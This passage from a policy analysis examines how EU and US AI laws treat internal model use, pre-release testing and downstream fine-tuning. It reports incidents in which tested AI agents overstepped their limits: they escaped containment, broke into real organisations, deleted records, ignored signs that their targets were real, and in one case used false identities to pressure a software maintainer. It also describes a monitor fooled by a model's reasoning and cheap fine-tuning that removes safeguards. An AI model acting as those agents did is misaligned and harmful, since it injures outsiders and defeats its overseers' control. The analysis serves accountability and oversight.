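A company that thinks the Act does not cover its internal model would see no reason to notify the Commission, so the AI Office might not know there was anything to dispute. The Office would have to learn of the model some other way before it could disagree.

### Summaries for California and New York

SB 53 and RAISE largely avoid the argument about scope because they mention internal use explicitly. Both require a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". A critical incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

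The company does not have to include test data, a detailed explanation of its methods or logs of what the model did in its confidential quarterly summaries. Officials can pass the summaries to other parts of government, but neither law gives them a way to check the summaries against the company's records.

"Extensively" could mean many users, long hours, access to important systems or heavy reliance on the results. Heron's maker could reasonably say that 500 engineers relying on Heron every day counts as extensive use and that ten engineers trying it for a week does not. For levels of use between those two, the company decides when the review is due.

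RAISE may not help at all during these months. If all of Heron's engineers are in California, Heron might lack the necessary link to New York until it goes on sale in June.

The summaries also cover less than Kwon and Casper ask about, because they concern only catastrophic risk. If Heron has doubled the speed of the company's research, such risks might appear sooner, but a summary could describe the current risk as low without mentioning the speedup.

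### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about internal use comes from a voluntary project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

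The new assessment was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company also told METR when each model had become available to most employees. Outsiders can't tell from release dates alone how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

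Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

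That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. The benchmarks alone are therefore decent evidence of a speed-up but weak evidence that it is close to two.

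METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On those central estimates, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. In informal polls, staff reported a far larger effect on their own work, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Both figures can be right, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run. The smaller figure is more useful for oversight.

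### What the public didn't get to see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

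*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the point that matters most for forecasting. METR itself wrote that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

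Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help other developers, including careless ones, do the same. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that a quarterly summary would probably have missed. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

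The public wording was true of the central estimate, so it would be hard to challenge under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But it still gave readers the impression of a comfortable distance from two, and correcting that impression took someone who had read both versions.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic made this decision itself, though METR could inform it.

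### The 14-day wait

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that after training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model internally for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company calls the wait an experiment. Amodei describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit, to prevent models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

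The rule at least applies at the right time, between the end of training and the first use in research. If Heron's maker had the same rule and finished training on 1 March, its engineers could not use Heron to improve its successor until 15 March. They could presumably still use it for customer support or safety research.

The two-week wait is about half as long as the period the Code gives as an example of enough time for an outside evaluation. The wait as announced does not depend on test results, so a worrying late finding would not automatically extend it, though Anthropic could choose to wait longer. The company also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities.

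*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much such a wait would delay automation if it stayed in force throughout a rapid rise in capabilities. The median delay was about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal minimum, the delays were about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The ranges around these figures are wide. Although Lifland favours a pause in AI research, the estimates suggest that Anthropic's small step would have a "non-negligible" effect.

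The same model suggests that Anthropic's other announcement, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic said it wanted time for security and alignment work, so the delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses those weeks well.

### What voluntary access can replace

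Voluntary access can provide some of the information that the law does not. For eleven weeks, METR knew more about Anthropic's unreleased models than the state summaries must include, and it could question the people who had built them. Such access may become more regular. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee.

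Embedded evaluation is a poor substitute for a duty, though, because the company chooses whether to allow it. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. Amodei argues that good practices spread when one company adopts them and its rivals have to compete for staff and customers who value them. This has probably happened with safety frameworks, and the White House has also encouraged embedded evaluators. But a company with something to hide has the least reason to let an evaluator in, and METR's findings about Anthropic are little evidence of what Heron's maker does between March and June.

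An evaluator also cannot force a company to act on its findings. If METR had concluded that an internal model was dangerous, it could have told Anthropic and, subject to redactions, warned the public, but it could not have ordered Anthropic to stop using the model.

Anthropic's reason for redacting the public report also doesn't justify keeping the same evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before they test a medicine on people. They accept that leaks and public-records laws are real dangers, and that an AI regulator would need secure facilities and staff able to understand the evidence. Mowshowitz backs a quicker remedy, a subpoena from Congress for the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows. That would show legislators what METR saw in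 the autumn of 2026, but they would need another subpoena for the next model.

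## Who answers when a model does harm during testing?

Testing a model that is good at breaking into computers can be dangerous. Between 21 July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents doing hacking exercises had attacked real people or organisations. All the regimes described so far rely on tests to find danger, but few of their rules concern harm that the tests cause.

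### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to their exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity was driven by an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet, but it had not given them all the safeguards of its public products. The agents got online, worked together, took some private data from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

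OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and the breach followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and said so publicly on 21 July.

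OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI has since quarantined the research model and delayed its largest training runs. It now requires this monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during testing. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is also centralising its response to incidents. This might have helped in May, when one team saw a warning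 sign that other teams needed to know about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

### Anthropic and its outside tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

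Irregular, the private testing firm, built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database of several hundred production records. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model entered a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

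Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later concluded in a longer assessment that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted some of its target's records, and it adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

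The change of view affects who is at fault. If a badly configured network was the only cause, Anthropic and Irregular could divide the blame. But if a model also continued despite signs that it was attacking third parties, part of the fault lies in how Anthropic trained it.

Anthropic now monitors its tests more thoroughly and sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also given METR broad access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. This is another reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate, which relies on a similar kind of monitor.

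### The British institute's own test

AISI's case is different because the institute chose the risky conditions itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

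In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties, then published its report in early August.

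Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the nine failures were not independent, because later agents found and used instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some exercises were also misconfigured, which made them look impossible to solve within the rules.

AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is also starting to monitor tests as they run and to check that each exercise has a legitimate solution.

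### What the rules required

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its own rules treat tests as a danger? | Partly. The framework requires security during development for models rated High. | Partly. The policy covers misalignment, but a test does not trigger a new analysis. | Partly. It had guidelines on isolating agents but allowed open internet access. |
| Did an AI law apply? | SB 53 did. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act did. | The same | Neither law puts duties on a government tester. |
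| Was a report due? | Perhaps in California, and in the EU if the Act applied | Probably not in California, but in the EU if the Act applied | Not from AISI under either law |
| Who had authority over the tester? | OpenAI's own managers | Anthropic, through its agreement with Irregular | Ministers, through the department that contains AISI |

In the companies' frameworks, tests are mainly a way to measure risk, which helps explain why the tests had weaker safeguards than the products. The harm was also far less than what counts as severe under OpenAI's framework.

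SB 53 requires a report on a "critical safety incident", but most of the events it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not disobedience, so it could not easily rely on this exemption. It is debatable whether its agents deceived OpenAI or merely went unnoticed. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

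Both companies have signed the EU's Code, as Tech Policy Press notes, and the Code requires signatories to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches. A Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* said on 31 July that both had informed the Commission before their incidents became public, though it remains unclear whether they had to.

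Ordinary law still applies when no AI law does. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit completely without merit. Laws against hacking usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and by OpenAI's account, nobody there knew what its agents were doing at Hugging Face until 20 July. A negligence claim would not require that knowledge, and the missed warnings would help support it. California's own lawsuit, filed in November, also challenges how OpenAI tested its models.

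### The AI Act's exclusion for testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until the model or system reaches the market or goes into service. According to the Act's preamble, the exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. A developer could hardly meet every duty for a product that changes daily, and the public normally has no contact with it before release. Unlike Article 2(6), which exempts models built solely for science, Article 2(8) also covers commercial products, but only until release.

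The exclusion's one express limit is that it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. A hospital's trial of a new diagnostic system on patients would be a typical case.

This limit is a poor fit for the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to be simulations, and neither was trying out a product on the organisations that its agents attacked. AISI connected its agents to the real internet, but its exercise had a simulated target. The drafters deliberately excluded testing but seem not to have considered a test that affects outsiders, so the Act does not address the point in dispute.

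The exclusion also makes it matter whether a test happens before or after release. Suppose Heron escapes from a test in May and damages a clinic's records in Lyon. Its maker can argue that the Act did not apply because Heron was not yet on the market. If the same thing happens in July, a month after release, the maker can no longer argue this.

### Does the exclusion cover an escape?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny). He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

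Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, says that the Act covers a model's entire life, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Article 55 gives this view some support. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models, and the word "development" would add very little if the Act applied only after release.

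Scannell's side can answer that the word still has a use, because once a company releases a model, it must account for risks that arose while the model was being built, such as a training flaw that survives in the finished product. On this reading, Article 55 does not extend regulation to unreleased models. The case against OpenAI is also harder to make because the company did not intend to release the model mainly responsible.

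An anonymous Commission official offered a compromise in which the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" but can enforce the Act if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU, so the condition is probably met.

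This is a sensible policy, but it is hard to find in the text and has a logical problem. A company cannot have broken a duty to assess the risk of an escape if that duty began only when the model escaped. To find a breach, the Commission would probably have to show that the duty already applied during the test, a position the official seemed to abandon.

The Commission could avoid part of this argument by looking at models that OpenAI had already released. Providers must secure such models and the infrastructure that holds them. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. If they could reach a released model, the AI Office could ask about that model's security without deciding whether the Act covers tests.

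Timing is another difficulty, because the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August, after all of these incidents. The Commission would have a stronger case against a fault that continued past that date, such as a risk assessment that still omitted escapes from tests.

### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to send information requests in late August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and left out some providers it was already in close dialogue with.

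A broad inquiry made sense because nobody knew how common such incidents were. After Anthropic's report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was fair, but AISI's report followed within days, and Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a model from Meta.

The first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security topic included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents.

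The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, helped write these questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) says the two companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The requirement to describe every instance may matter most, because panel members had worried that many incidents go unreported, and even a company searching for incidents can miss one, as Anthropic did in its first search.

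Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". The AI Office could therefore learn a lot even if the companies are right that the Act does not cover their tests.

In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Those people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory goes further than the anonymous official's because it would apply the duty before the escape.

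Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, lets a company see the file and answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing before any fine.

The Commission has also promised to prioritize guidance on the research exemptions. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* gives no date, and the Commission does not appear to have issued the guidance yet. It made the promise in response to questions about research on medicines and medical devices in particular, so the guidance might not mention escaped agents at all. Even if it does, only the courts could settle what Article 2(8) means.

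### What a decision would settle

If the Commission found a breach on the bolder theory and the courts agreed, a developer's duty to manage risk would cover its own tests. Before the first hacking exercise, Heron's maker would have to consider how to isolate Heron, who would watch it and who could stop the test. Developers would also find it harder to argue that a model used for internal research is outside the Act until release.

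A narrower decision, based on the escape and its effects in Europe, would not affect well-contained tests. It would give companies a strong reason to contain their models, but regulators would usually act only after the damage was done.

If the companies won on Article 2(8), tests before release would remain subject to ordinary law, state law and the companies' own promises until the EU amended the Act. The case could also end without resolving the Article 2(8) dispute, if the Commission closed it after the companies improved their practices or a court rejected a fine because of the timing. The case would not decide whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation.

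### Who oversees the evaluators?

Even a clear win for the Commission would not directly bind Irregular or AISI, because the Act puts its duties on providers of models and systems. The Code requires signatories to choose outside evaluators with suitable information security, but it is unclear whether that includes keeping an agent off the internet. No regime described here licenses evaluators or inspects their test environments.

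Most of the control over a private tester comes from its customers. Anthropic's new requirements for its testing partners are useful, but they cover only Anthropic's tests. Irregular also tests models for OpenAI, which would have to set its own requirements.

Because AISI is part of a government department, ministers can instruct it and must answer for it in Parliament. But the institute itself designed the test, discovered the problem, investigated it and decided what to publish. It did this openly and was frank about its own mistakes in its report. The Record reported that this incident and those at the companies raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, and one institute's good conduct does not settle them.

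All three organisations turned to METR for an outside review, although AISI was still working out the terms when it published its report. METR has the right expertise, but it can investigate only what the organisations agree to show it. It is also a small group that evaluates models itself, so it would be poorly placed to review a failure in one of its own tests.

The need for oversight will grow if the Code works as intended, because more outside evaluators will handle models with few safeguards. OpenAI could not contain its own agents, and most evaluators have far less money and fewer security staff.

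*Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that more than 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have called for developers to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking. That rule would have required AISI to justify its open connection in advance. It would have helped less in the other two cases, because Anthropic and Irregular believed the connection was already closed, and OpenAI's agents found a way around the controls. For such a default to work, someone outside the test would need to check the isolation, and no regime gives anyone that job.

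## Who is responsible for a model that someone else has fine-tuned?

In August, the security firm trains Heron on records of past break-ins, creating a version that the June assessment did not cover. The firm almost certainly has no duties as a model provider under the EU's AI Act, because it used far too little computing power for those duties to apply. Heron's maker keeps its own duties, but how much it can do about the new version depends largely on who holds the weights.

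### What a little training can change

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests or more capable of carrying them out. The first change is much easier to make, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and a little more training can undo that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which researchers spent under $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta. Other researchers found that training on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a customer can weaken them unintentionally.

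Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (2026) presents a set of tests that attack a model's safeguards by training it further or directly changing its internal workings. The attacks defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models tested (models whose weights anyone can download), according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). That result doesn't show how dangerous each model becomes, because removing safeguards doesn't make a weak model more capable.

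OpenAI tried to measure that danger before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars improving it. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none (nearly 0%) and kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology, with expert data and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with practice hacking challenges.

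They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

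This was a good design because it tested the model a determined attacker would have, rather than the version OpenAI published. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so if anything they overstated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But their reassuring result depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak by today's standards.

Open models have since moved closer to the frontier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports AISI's finding from July that, on cyber tasks, the leading open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyber. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model with similar abilities would appear between March and June 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI's evidence from longer exercises covers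 only a few cyber ranges.

In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This count doesn't show how capable the models are or how many people use them.

Ordinary derivatives can cause problems too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of fine-tuned versions of two small open models, describes a supply-chain risk that organisations may take such versions from public sites without repeating the original safety training. Heron's hosting company does much the same when it adopts the security firm's version in October.

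### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

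If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. The threshold for modifying it is about 3.3 × 10^25. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (roughly, each number in the weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word). If the model has 10^11 parameters and a customer fine-tunes it on 10^8 tokens, the customer uses

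6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

The threshold is over 500,000 times higher than this, even though the customer's 10^8 tokens are roughly the length of 750 novels. The customer would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach it. Even the fallback threshold is about 55,000 times what the customer used.

Heron took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so its threshold is 10^26, ten times the amount at which the Act presumes a model built from scratch poses systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, and it wanted to treat modifiers of large and small models equally. That is fair to the modifiers, but it gives the largest allowance to people modifying the largest models, which are often the most dangerous.

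Under the fallback, a customer who used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune Heron would exceed the threshold only if it couldn't find out how much compute was used to train Heron. Heron's maker could spare such customers a great deal of work by publishing that figure.

An earlier draft was stricter. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which was still 50 times what the customer in the example used. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes another test in the draft, under which a modifier would also become a provider if its work first took the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP. This would have made it harder for companies to avoid the Act's heaviest duties by splitting a training run between them.

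The final section on modifiers omits that test. A company could therefore add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to someone else's 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, bringing the total above 10^25, and still be well under the one-third mark. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller model among the known ways to reach frontier abilities without crossing a compute threshold.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But it would be awkward to fine a firm that had relied on the Commission's own number.

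### Which duties follow

Summaries of the rule can mislead a company that crosses the threshold. The European Commission's own questions and answers describe the duties as limited to documenting the modification and the new training data, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, also describes them as limited to the modification.

The guidelines apply this limit only to the ordinary duties, such as technical documentation and the summary of training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, they presume that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties for such models, including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. A company that read only summaries of the guidelines could miss these duties, which make up most of its work.

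Under this rule, a company that used slightly less than 10^26 FLOP to modify Heron would normally have no obligations as a model provider, while one that used slightly more would have nearly all the obligations that Heron's maker has.

The European Commission justifies the full duties by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from such a large modification. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the rule relies on that provider's assessment to cover them. The evidence that providers can do this is poor. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's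 behaviour, and doubted that one would arrive soon.

Responsibility can also move without any further training. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. Even a small firm could take on a provider's duties this way if it ignored a licence term excluding the EU.

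### What stays with the original developer

The Code gives Heron's maker some responsibility for what others might do to Heron. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks or hostile fine-tuning, well enough for the way the company releases the model. The Code's evaluation rules also include fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities. The maker should therefore find out before June how Heron behaves after being trained to misbehave.

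After release, the maker must monitor the model, and the Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums to see how people use it. Signatories also recognise that working with downstream modifiers is important, but the Code does not require the modifiers to cooperate.

The maker has far more control if the security firm uses the maker's own fine-tuning service. The firm uploads data, and the maker trains and runs the new version on its own computers.

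| | The developer's own service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can screen it. | The developer never sees it. |
| Testing the new version | Possible before the customer uses it | Possible only if someone publishes or shares it |
| Monitoring use | The developer can log requests and block harmful answers. | Users can remove any filters and work in private. |
| Stopping misuse | The developer can shut the version down. | Copies stay in circulation. |
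| Security duties under the Code | They continue. | They end at publication. |

A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who has modified a model through such a service. If Heron's maker counts as the modifier, the August version is another version of Heron, because under the guidelines further training by the original provider never creates a new model. The maker's duties would then cover it no matter how little computing the training used. The Commission would decide this case by case, so a company that sells fine-tuning should assume it may have to answer for the results.

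*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights "misses the target" because fine-tuning services are vulnerable too. It cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten examples for less than 20 cents. *TamperBench* adds that attackers can disguise harmful training data so that it passes a company's checks.

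These fair points show that secret weights alone do not make a closed model safe. But the important difference between hosted and downloaded models is what the developer can do after an attack. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, notes that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model and see who is using it for what. If the maker discovers in September that the security firm's version will help anyone break into hospitals on request, it can switch off a hosted version that afternoon, but nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

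### When the weights are public

Measure 5.1 is very hard to satisfy through safeguards inside an open-weight model. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would take nearly as much work to remove as retraining the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning but reports that researchers have so far struggled to build robust ones. Some methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it, and attackers have broken leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Saad Hossain, who led the 21-model study, said defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee a model's safety once anyone can modify it (quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*).

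Developers can release separate filters alongside a model, which help honest companies build safer products, but an attacker can simply leave them out.

The Code does not ban publishing a model's weights, but a signatory that can't make its safeguards robust should publish them only if the risk would be acceptable without those safeguards. That is the sensible way to read Measure 5.1 together with the rule that a signatory may proceed only when risks are acceptable. On this reading, an experiment like OpenAI's with gpt-oss is close to a minimum for a responsible release. A lax company could still conclude, under its own criteria, that a very capable model's risks are acceptable.

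A mistake would be hard to correct, because withdrawing the model would stop only new downloads from the official source. For an open release, the Code's suggestion to keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually is therefore more useful than most of its other suggested safeguards.

Publication ends the security duties in Commitment 6 but not the safety duties, so the developer must still monitor the model and update its report. But the developer has much less information to work with, because private users don't send it their logs.

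The exemption in Commitment 6 for models less capable than a public one could also affect Heron. If an open model overtakes Heron in January 2028, seven months after Heron's release, the Code would no longer require the maker to secure Heron's weights. That makes sense if the open model is better at everything, because a thief would gain little by stealing Heron. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. If the open model were better at mathematics but worse at hacking, Heron would still be worth stealing for its hacking ability. The Code requires interpretation in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could reasonably insist that the exemption apply only if the open model is more capable than Heron in each dangerous ability.

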